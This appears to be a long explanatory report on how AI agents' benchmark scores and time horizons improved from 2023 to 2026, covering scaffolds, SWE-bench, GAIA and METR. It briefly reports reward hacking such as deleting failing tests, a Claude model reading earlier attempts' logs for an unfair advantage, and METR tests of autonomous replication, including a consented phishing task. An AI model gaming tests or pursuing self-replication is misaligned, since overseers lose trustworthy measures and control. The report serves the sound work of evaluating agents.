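# How fast AI agents improved, 2023–2026: test scores, time horizons and what they show

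## What an agent is and how its abilities are scored

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and repeatedly acts on the results of its earlier actions. By itself, a language model takes in text and produces more text. With tools, it can do jobs with many steps, such as repairing a program or placing an order on a website. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much of this work agents can finish without human help. At first they used the share of a fixed list of tasks that agents complete, and since 2025 they have also used how long those tasks take people.

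### The agent loop

The scaffold, which many writers call the "harness", is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs the loop. In each turn, the scaffold sends the model a record of the run so far, which contains the instructions, the earlier actions and their results. The model writes its next action, usually a command in an agreed format. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the record. The loop repeats with the longer record until the model signals that the job is finished or the run hits a limit.

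Suppose a user of a calendar library reports that the program crashes on the date 29 February 2024, and a developer passes the report to an agent. The model first searches the code for the function that reads dates and finds one file. Second, it prints the file, which contains a table of month lengths with 28 days for February. Third, it writes and runs a short script that feeds the date to the function, and the program crashes. Fourth, it edits the file so that every fourth year gets a 29th of February. Fifth, it runs the script again, and there is no crash. Sixth, it runs all the library's tests, and one fails because the new code treats 1900 as a leap year, which it was not. Seventh, it adds the rule for centuries. Eighth, it runs the tests again, they all pass, and it ends the run.

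*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early and influential scaffold for this sort of job, with its own commands for moving around a code repository, editing files and running tests.

### What a task suite contains

To turn the calendar bug into a test item, an evaluator has to give the agent instructions (here, the user's report) and an environment (a copy of the library from before the bug was fixed, on an isolated machine). Each attempt should start from a clean copy. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, describes internal tests in which the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the log of code changes left by earlier attempts.

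SWE-bench Verified, a widely used suite of bug reports from popular Python projects, scores an agent's work by running the project's tests after the agent finishes. The agent passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do. Its closing message doesn't affect the score. Similarly, if an agent that books flights says it has made a reservation, a good scoring rule checks the airline's database for it. Evaluators can also ask people or another language model to grade the work. Most well-known suites rely on automatic scoring because it is inexpensive and gives the same result every time, but this excludes tasks whose success a program cannot check.

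The evaluator also sets a limit on steps, time or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Many suites include a human baseline, which is the score or time of people who attempt the same tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the non-profit evaluator METR keeps updated, most of the human times come from professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. METR thinks these times probably overstate how long the tasks take in ordinary work, because people new to a task lack the background of someone who does it every day.

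Any of these parts can be faulty. Anthropic mentions METR tasks whose instructions set a lower target score than the scoring program required, so a model that followed the instructions failed and one that ignored them could pass. To guard against such faults, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested each scoring program before any model saw the task. The program had to pass the correct solution and fail both an empty answer and a deliberately corrupted solution. An independent reviewer who then tried to fool the finished programs still found six ways to do it, all of them implementation errors.

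### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has $N$ necessary steps and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before, it completes the whole task with probability $p^N$. At 95% reliability per step, the agent completes a 20-step task with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so it fails nearly two times in three.

| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
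|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | about 0 | 0.7% | 61% |

Setting $p^N$ equal to one half gives $N = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which for small error rates is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of 99% success per step, where overall success drops below one half at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, this happens at 693 steps. So if the formula held, a model with a tenth of the error rate could manage tasks ten times as long, even though the two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

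The formula does not hold exactly, because steps are not independent. Agents fix some of their mistakes, as in the calendar example. If an agent fixed four out of five mistakes without risking new ones, a 5% error rate per step would act like a 1% rate, and the chance of finishing 20 steps would rise from 36% to 82%. Steps also tend to succeed or fail together when they depend on the same thing, such as whether the model has understood how a library works.

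Data from Wan and colleagues at Postman, which makes software for developers, can be compared with the formula. Their suite consists of requests to simulated online services, given to an agent either as single subtasks or as chains of up to 20 that depend on one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If the subtasks in a chain succeeded or failed independently, it would pass about 35% of chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Repair doesn't explain all of that gap, because a "20-subtask" chain offers fewer than 20 separate chances to fail. Scoring covers only the last subtask and the earlier ones on which it depends, and successful runs on the longest chains typically needed just 14 calls to the service. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the scoring effect.

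Other data point the opposite way. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one open model, Qwen3 30B, passed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks roughly four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. The proposed explanation is that an agent tends to stick with a wrong hypothesis once it has formed one. However, the average across all ten models in the study fell less than the formula predicts, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to 34%.

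*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out a further problem with studies of what happens after a first error. Hard tasks produce more first errors and also more later ones, so some of the apparent failure to recover may just reflect the difficulty of the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that nobody has confirmed as a law, and finds that long runs tend to either end well or go badly off track. The formula seems useful for explaining why long tasks are hard, but it is a poor way to predict any particular score.

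### A score belongs to a model, a scaffold and a budget

A model needs a scaffold to take the test, and scaffolds differ a good deal, though people usually attach the score to the model alone ("model X gets 70%"). *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes several scaffolds for software repair. SWE-agent has specially designed commands, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a general-purpose command line. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and validating the repair.

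Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a suite that tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. According to Anthropic, the same model scored 95% after researchers corrected faults in the tasks and the scoring and moved it to a less restrictive scaffold. The 95% reflects both changes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

Evaluators choose scaffolds in two ways. Wan and colleagues ran all 19 models in one plain scaffold, which makes the comparison fair but may understate the ability of a model that would do better with different tools. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to pick a scaffold that suits each new model, then runs the real test. That comes closer to measuring the model's best performance, but some of the difference between two METR scores may come from the scaffolds.

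The last part of the setup is the budget, which includes a limit on tokens or time. After each evaluation, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often did cheap, simple tasks faster than people but fell behind as tasks grew harder and budgets larger. So whether the agent or the human does better can depend on how much each may spend.

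The number of attempts is also a kind of budget. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a 98% chance of at least one success in three tries and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. On the APIFlow tasks, the share that a model passed at least once in five attempts ranged from 85% for the weakest model to 92% for the strongest, while the share that it passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The chance of at least one success may matter most to someone who can check the results and discard the bad ones, but the chance of succeeding every time matters more for an agent that sends real payments.

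### Saturation, contamination and reward hacking

A suite is saturated when the best models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a suite measures well only while it includes both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it cannot. Without enough failures, the suite can't show the upper limit of the model's ability.

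Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or their answers, so a pass may reflect memory. Some test designers, including Wan and colleagues, put a unique string of characters in every task to help developers filter the test out of their training data. This works only if developers apply the filter.

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. In the calendar example, an agent could delete the failing test. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may contain reward hacking, and human reviewers then decide which of those runs to score again.

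Saturation hides progress. Contamination and reward hacking make it look larger than it is, so a rising score can be wrong in either direction.

### METR

Many of the measurements of agents since 2023 come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It began as ARC Evals, a project within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit for AI safety research, and became a separate organisation under its present name in December 2023. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR had about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, in the spring of 2026. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked on safety research at OpenAI. METR says it aims to find out whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them, and most of its research has measured what agents can do.

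Foundations, individuals and other donors fund METR. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts significant free use of the companies' models and relies on them for access to models that are not yet public. It has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments.

METR's best-known contribution is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the time that people typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the most recent revision in November 2026. The revision includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's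 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Timeline of the main suites and measurements

Academic suites appear here under the date of the conference that published them. AgentBench, WebArena and SWE-bench had circulated as preprints since 2023.

| Date | Suite or measurement |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | AgentBench (mixed tasks), WebArena (websites), SWE-bench (software repair) |
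| August 2024 | AppWorld (everyday apps); SWE-bench Verified |
| December 2024 | OSWorld (desktop computers) |
| March 2025 | First time horizons (TH1.0) |
| April 2025 | τ-bench (customer service) |
| January 2026 | Time horizons on a larger task set (TH1.1) |
| 2026 | Terminal-Bench (command-line work), as a preprint |
| May 2026 | Notice that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1 |
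| November 2026 | Time horizons with longer, more open-ended tasks (TH2) |

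## 2023: the first agent tests and their near-zero scores

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the developer Toran Richards published Auto-GPT, a program that ran the model in a loop to pursue whatever goal the user typed in. Similar programs appeared within days and drew a lot of public interest, but nobody had a standard way to measure how often they worked. Four sets of tests came out between August and December.

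*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in eight small environments, such as a Linux command line and a simulated online shop. In October, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could repair real faults in popular software. A month later, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested AI assistants on questions that people find easy but that take several steps to answer. Finally, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described an attempt by METR (then ARC Evals) to measure whether agents could get by in the world without human help.

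| Suite | Tasks | Rule for success | Best result in 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 1,091 test items in 8 environments | Differs by environment, some with partial credit | GPT-4: from 17% to 78%, depending on the environment | Not measured |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 reported issues from 12 Python projects | All the relevant tests pass | Claude 2: 1.96% | Not measured, though a developer had fixed every issue |
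| GAIA | 466 questions | The short answer matches the correct one | GPT-4 with plugins: 15% | 92% |
| ARC Evals/METR | 12 open-ended tasks | A person judges the run complete, partial or not complete | Best agent: 4 of 12 tasks | Not measured |

Scores were near zero on SWE-bench and on the hardest GAIA questions, but GPT-4 did quite well in some AgentBench environments.

### The tasks and how the evaluators scored them

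The AgentBench environments include querying a database, looking up facts in a large network of linked data, playing a card game and doing household chores in a text simulation ("Put a pan on the dining table"). Liu and colleagues estimated that each item takes between 5 and 50 turns. They scored the command-line, database and household tasks by the share of items a model completed. They gave partial credit in some other environments, such as a puzzle game where the model asks yes-or-no questions to work out a hidden story and is scored on the share of the story it recovers.

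To combine such different scores, they divided a model's result in each environment by the average result of all the models tested, then averaged the eight ratios. GPT-4 completed 78% of the household chores against an average of 13%, a ratio of 6. In the online shop it scored 61 against an average of 31, a ratio of 2. Its overall score was 4.01, ahead of Claude 2 from Anthropic at 2.49 and the best freely downloadable model, Code Llama 34B, at 0.96. An overall score of 4 therefore means four times as good as the average model tested in 2023. That average included many weak models, so the overall score is a poor guide to how close GPT-4 was to being useful. The raw percentages are more informative.

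For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each developer's fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which the fix made at least one failing test pass. The average project had about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the median fix changed around 15 lines in a single function. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the right place to edit.

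GPT-4 already scored 86% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge on which non-specialists score about 35%. Mialon and colleagues thought that making exams ever harder for people was the wrong response, so they built GAIA from questions that people answer reliably and models do not. One of the easiest asks how many patients a clinical trial on acne enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. A question from the hardest level starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. Answering it requires identifying the one who looks smaller, finding out which group of astronauts he belonged to, and naming the member of that group who spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was.

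Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and five steps, and Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps. Level 3 has no limit on either. Every question has one short answer, so a program can score responses by checking for a near-exact match. The researchers kept the answers to 300 questions private. People got 92% right, typically taking from 6 minutes on the simplest questions to 17 minutes on the most complex. GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as web search) got 15%, scoring no more than 30% on Level 1 and zero on Level 3.

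Unlike the other three, the METR report was meant to find out how far agents were from "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment and colleagues used this term for the combined ability to earn money, buy computing power with it, install copies of oneself on new machines and switch strategies when one fails. They picked 12 tasks that they thought any system with this ability should be able to do, so failing them is evidence that an agent lacks the ability, but passing them would not show that an agent has it. The tasks range from finding a password in a file system to setting up a Bitcoin wallet, running an open language model on a rented server and carrying out a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part.

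They built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Claude, and ran each agent once on every task. People supervised the runs, approved actions with outside effects and judged the results. When a model refused on ethical grounds, the supervisor edited out the refusal, because the aim was to measure what the agents could do. Of the 48 runs, 9 succeeded, and the report labels 3 more as partial successes. All four agents found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two found a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the ten most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

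### One SWE-bench task from the issue to the hidden tests

One of the tasks comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reported that HuberRegressor, a tool that fits a line to data while limiting the influence of outliers, crashed when the input table contained true/false values instead of numbers. The user included code to reproduce the crash and said that HuberRegressor should convert such values to numbers automatically, as LinearRegression, a similar tool, already does.

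The evaluators restored the library to its state just before the developers fixed the fault. They gave Claude 2 the text of the report, the file to be repaired and an example of the required answer format, a patch that lists the lines to remove and add. Claude 2's patch added a small function to convert true/false values into decimal numbers and called it at the start of the fitting routine.

The scoring program then took a fresh copy of the old library, added the developers' updated tests, applied Claude 2's patch and ran the tests. One of them, test_huber_bool, had failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix. Nine others had passed both before and after the fix, and were included to catch a patch that broke something else. Claude 2 had not seen the tests. All ten passed with its patch, so the task counted as solved.

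The developers' own fix was simpler. They switched on an option in the library's existing input-checking function that converts input to numbers. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that models also wrote basic code from scratch in other cases, ignoring what the project already provided. The tests can't detect this, so a pass shows that the code works but not that a maintainer would want to keep it.

In one task, the tests caught a faulty fix to Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The issue described wrong formatting that appeared when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained for this kind of work, found the right function among more than 1,500 lines of text and edited it. But the edited function behaved as if the setting were always on, so it failed a test that turned the setting off.

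Some fixes introduce a new function, and their tests call it by a name that nobody could guess from the issue. Jimenez and colleagues removed these tasks.

### What went wrong

Agents often got stuck repeating themselves. Liu and colleagues found that 82% of runs on the puzzles and 68% on the network of facts hit the limit on turns or fell into repetition. Those shares cover all the models, including many weak ones, but the METR agents, which used the best models of the time, had the same problem. More than half of one METR agent's failed tasks ended in a loop. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet but then failed because it got stuck in a loop trying to get the wallet's credentials.

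The models also often failed to follow the rules of the test interface. In AgentBench's household chores, 64% of runs ended because the model chose an action that didn't exist. In the database environment, 53% ended because the model's reply was in the wrong format. In SWE-bench, Claude 2 was given files chosen by a search program and produced a patch that could be applied to the code in only 43% of cases. GPT-4, tested on a random quarter of the tasks, did so in 15% of cases and solved none of them.

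Some of the METR agents lost information when they handed parts of a task to fresh copies of the model. Each copy saw only the message that came with the assignment, and Kinniment and colleagues found that these messages often left out essentials such as account passwords. In the phishing task, the first message did not mention that the target was at Harvard, so the copy researched a different person with the same name, and the agent based its email on the wrong person's career. The run lasted more than a hundred actions and ended with the agent repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting company's sign-up page.

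When an error message explained the problem, GPT-4 could often fix it. For instance, it corrected the permissions on a key file after the server returned an error about them. When the cause was less obvious, the agents tended to misidentify it, for example by deciding that their login details were invalid when the fault was in their own code. They also made up information, including the names and email addresses of a company's new employees.

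The Claude agent failed a task that required it to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash. It guessed where the scaffold was without looking, wrote a restart script based on that guess, and tested the script with a command that stopped any program with the scaffold's name. The scaffold was running on another machine. If it had been on the same one, the agent would have shut itself down.

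### Weak scaffolds, strict scoring or weak models

The launch version of SWE-bench did not test agents as this report defines them. The model had no tools and could not run code. It received files chosen by a keyword search and wrote one patch. In the setting where Claude 2 scored 1.96%, the search found all the files that needed editing in 26% of tasks and at least one of them in 35%. In roughly two-thirds of tasks, therefore, Claude 2 saw none of the code it had to change.

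Jimenez and colleagues measured how much bad search mattered by giving the model exactly the files that the developers had edited. Claude 2's score rose to 4.8%, and to 5.9% when they also cut those files down to the lines around the edit. Bad search had therefore cut Claude 2's score by more than half, but even without the search problem it failed 94% of the tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped to let the model run the tests and try again. Jimenez and colleagues suspected that this would be valuable and encouraged others to try agents on the tasks.

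Claude 2's score would have been low even under a looser scoring rule. When given the right files, it solved 110 tasks completely. In another 61, it passed at least one of the tests that the fix was supposed to make pass, but failed another test. Counting all of these as successes would raise the score from 4.8% to about 7.5%. Most of the other patches either had no effect on the tests or broke something without fixing anything.

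Some of the tasks were also unfair. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) mentions overly specific tests, vague descriptions and complicated set-up requirements, problems that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later tried to remove in SWE-bench Verified. But these problems don't explain the low 2023 scores, because even if half the tasks had been impossible, Claude 2 would have solved only about 4% of the rest.

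AgentBench used one simple scaffold for every model. It kept only about the last 3,500 tokens of each run, and in the database environment a single badly formatted reply ended the attempt. Liu and colleagues suspected that some models failed there because they fell back on formats learned in training. A more forgiving scaffold would surely have raised some scores. But with the same scaffold and rules, success rates on household chores ranged from 0% for several small models to 78% for GPT-4, which is hard to explain except by differences between the models.

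GAIA allows the reverse comparison, of one model in several scaffolds. *Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent framework, lists GPT-4 at about 10% on the easiest level and Auto-GPT at 15%. GPT-4 with plugins scored up to 30% in the original tests, so the right tools could perhaps triple the score on easy questions. On the middle level, Auto-GPT did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 (0.6% against 1.9%), and on the hardest level all three got 0%. Strict answer matching probably had little effect on the scores, since Mialon and colleagues found that models of GPT-4's class followed the answer format easily.

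The METR results support the same conclusion. The results table identifies the agents only by number, but the descriptions of individual runs make it fairly clear which is which. GPT-4 completed two tasks with a bare scaffold that only let it run commands and write down its reasoning, and four with a fuller scaffold that included a web browser. The two extra tasks both involved reading web pages, and METR had used one of them, the BBC list, while developing the browser. The browser did not help GPT-4 complete any of the harder tasks.

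An early, pre-release version of GPT-4 completed fewer tasks than the released version in nearly the same scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues took this as a possible sign that further training, even for unrelated purposes, improves an agent. The early version also had a much shorter memory, so training may not explain the whole difference.

Better scaffolds could probably have doubled or tripled many of the 2023 scores, though on the hardest tasks the scores would often have stayed at zero. The scaffolds were only a few months old, and nobody had yet put serious effort into training models to use them. The scores fairly reflect what a competent team could get out of these models in 2023, but they probably understate what the models could have done with two more years of work on the software around them.

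### What people concluded at the time

In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues were surprised at how well the best models did, and they called GPT-4's performance on household chores a sign of practical usability. But they also wrote that even GPT-4 did not qualify as a "practically usable agent". *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2023, said the testing of agents was in its infancy and reported that the best GPT-4 agent on WebArena, a suite of realistic websites, succeeded 10.59% of the time.

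Mialon and colleagues made the largest claims for their test, GAIA. They thought that a system able to solve it would be a milestone in AI research and arguably a competent form of general AI. They also related the time people took to answer its questions to an existing proposal for grading AI systems by how long people need for a task. Under that proposal, a "one-minute AGI" would beat most experts given one minute on most tasks. METR's time horizons, which came more than a year later, also measure tasks by human time but define success differently.

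In the METR report, Kinniment and colleagues were the most careful about the future. They concluded that the four agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, and that casual users were highly unlikely to get these models close to it without further training. They would not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, because scaffolds were new and likely to improve quickly, further training could help a lot, and they knew of no evidence that results on tasks like theirs improve smoothly as models grow. For a model trained with about 100 times the effective computing power, they wanted new tests during training.

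This caution was sensible, because scores later rose. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, got 3.8% on SWE-bench with the original set-up and scaffold, nearly double Claude 2's result. Much larger gains followed once researchers gave models tools and let them run code. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4 at 64.8% on GAIA's public questions.

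## 2024–2025: rapid gains on software and machine-learning tasks

Jimenez and colleagues had suspected that models would do better on SWE-bench if they could run code, see the errors and try again. In 2024 several teams built agents that did this, and by August the best one solved 20% of the full suite, ten times the share Claude 2 had solved. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of a cleaned-up subset.

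### The first agents on SWE-bench

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent for software development. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen tasks, or 13.86%. For each task, it received the issue text and a copy of the code and had up to 45 minutes. Cognition deleted the later history of each project so that Devin couldn't copy the real fix, and restored the test files after each run in case Devin had changed them.

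In one scikit-learn task, Devin added a line of code exactly as suggested in the issue, but the line used a variable that had not yet been defined. Devin ran the tests, saw the errors and corrected the code. A model that had to submit one patch without running it could easily have failed there.

Cognition did not say which models Devin used, so its result doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Yang and colleagues isolated the scaffold's effect in May 2024 by testing GPT-4 Turbo in three set-ups on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of the tasks when a search program chose the files and the model wrote one patch, 11% as an agent with an ordinary command line, and 18% as an agent with SWE-agent's special commands. Slightly more than half of the gain came from letting the model act and see the results, and the rest from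 commands designed for it.

SWE-agent's file viewer displays 100 lines at a time, because the model scored 12.7% when it saw whole files, compared with 18% with the 100-line viewer. Its editing command checks the syntax of each change and rejects broken ones. Without that command, the score fell to 10.3%. Search results appear as one short list. When the model could step through the results one by one, as people do in a code editor, it tended to look at every match and use up its budget. It scored 12% that way, compared with 15.7% with no search command.

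On the full suite, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.31% with the search program and 12.47% with SWE-agent. Devin scored 13.86% but attempted only a quarter of the tasks, so its score is too close to SWE-agent's to tell which agent was better.

### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

Some of the remaining failures came from flaws in the tasks. In one task, a user complained that a scikit-learn function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the repaired code to show a warning whose exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench removed such tasks.

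OpenAI asked 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. Of the roughly 540 tasks left, it kept as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and picked the rest at random to reach 500.

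With the Agentless scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the full suite and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has fewer long tasks. Only 9% would take over an hour, compared with about 22% of the original tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar length, especially short ones, so removing unfair tasks seems to have mattered too. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that passed the review, the two scores imply that GPT-4o solved about 8% of the rejected tasks, so some of those were solvable. OpenAI says its filter was probably too strict.

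For these reasons, Devin's 13.86% on the full suite is not comparable with GPT-4o's 33.2% on Verified. Lite is a third version of the test, on which the best agents scored 43% in early August 2024, compared with 20% on the full suite.

Even two scores labelled "Verified" may cover different tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and that Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some tasks don't run reliably on every company's machines. Epoch leaves out 16 and estimates that this barely changes the scores. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* has only 50 tasks, so each one is worth two percentage points. The names are also easy to mix up. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, first described a set of results as covering all 2,294 original tasks,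 then corrected this to the 500 in Verified.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

Most of the scores since late 2024 are the developers' own. Anthropic published the score for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores for OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appear in work by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab and in Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). Those for the newer Claude models come from ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* and There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of self-reported results. The last score comes from *SWE-bench Verified* by Vals AI, a testing company that ran the benchmark itself.

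| Date | Model | Scaffold | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | None (file search, one patch) | Full suite (2,294) | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | Not named | Devin | 570 from the full suite | 13.86% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | Full suite | 12.47% |
| August 2024 | Best public entry | Not given | Full suite | 20% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | Verified (500) | 33.2% |
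| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic's, with two tools | Verified | 49% |
| December 2024 | o3 | Chosen by OpenAI | Verified | 71.7% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom | Verified (489) | 70.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Chosen by Anthropic | Verified (500) | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Chosen by Anthropic | Verified | 80.8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Chosen by Anthropic | Verified | 87.6% |
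| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 97.0% |

The biggest jump came in late 2024 with o3, a reasoning model, which is a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Scores then levelled off, and between November 2025 and February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported 80% to 81% for their best models. Within months, scores rose to 97%. Epoch AI now labels the suite flawed, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because the scores are so high.

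### What produced the gains

A better scaffold can greatly raise the same model's score. OpenAI found that GPT-4's results on Lite ranged from 2.7% in an early scaffold to 28.3% in the best one. The differences were proportionally smaller in later comparisons. According to Brand and Denain, GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold.

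By 2026 an elaborate scaffold no longer guaranteed a better score. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The Codex and Claude Code runs cost half as much or less, though, so the models may have done less work in them.

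By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which used a different suite of software tasks, found that OpenAI's models did better in Codex than with a bare command line. The gain was 25 percentage points for GPT-5 but only 4 for GPT-5.4. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 gained 12 and 15 points. So a good scaffold still helps, and it seems to help weaker models most.

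The effect of the model is easiest to see in tests that use the same scaffold for every model. Vals AI ran nearly all its tests in mini-SWE-agent and grouped the results by how long OpenAI's reviewers thought each task would take a developer.

| Model (all in mini-SWE-agent) | Verified score | Under 15 minutes | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% | 0.69 million |
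| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% | 0.58 million |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% | 1.04 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 50% | 0.98 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 95% | 98% | 0.51 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 1.09 million |

GPT-5.6 Sol used the same scaffold as GPT-5 and slightly fewer tokens, but solved 96% of the tasks, compared with GPT-5's 69%. The gain must therefore come from the model, though it could reflect memory of the tasks as well as greater skill. The improvement was largest on the longer tasks, of which there are only 42. The time estimates are also rough. Brand and Denain mention that when METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

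Small differences in these tables mean little. Willison reports that the SWE-bench team's own leaderboard, which uses mini-SWE-agent, had Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, by 76.8% to 75.6%. Vals AI used the same scaffold and tasks and found Opus 4.6 ahead, by 78.2% to 76.4%.

Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the improvement in the models. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Any software project with good tests provides such a check, so developers can create training tasks in much the same way as Jimenez and colleagues created SWE-bench. Reasoning models such as o3 were trained this way. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from this training, because the developers of the leading models seldom publish scores from before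 and after it, and a new model usually differs from the last one in other ways too.

The public evidence is therefore indirect. Anthropic noticed that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions where those models had kept repeating the same mistake. Training against tests would reward both behaviors. Brand and Denain observe that developers prepare their models for some scaffolds more than others. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for R1-0528 in Agentless, but the model scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools.

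Larger budgets were the other source of gains. With GPT-4 Turbo, each task that SWE-agent solved cost $1.59 on average, compared with $0.13 when the model wrote a single patch. The Stanford lab's CodeMonkeys system used still more computation per task and scored 57.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 49% for the same model in Anthropic's simple scaffold. The lab's method for choosing among candidate patches reached 66.2% when it drew on the entries of several top agents. On SWE-rebench, another software leaderboard, the open model GPT-OSS-120B nearly doubled its score in a mode that lets it reason for longer.

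Good scores have since become much cheaper. GPT-5 solved 69% of Verified in Vals AI's tests at $0.27 per task. GPT-5.6 Luna, a later model, solved 93% at $0.04.

### Machine-learning tasks

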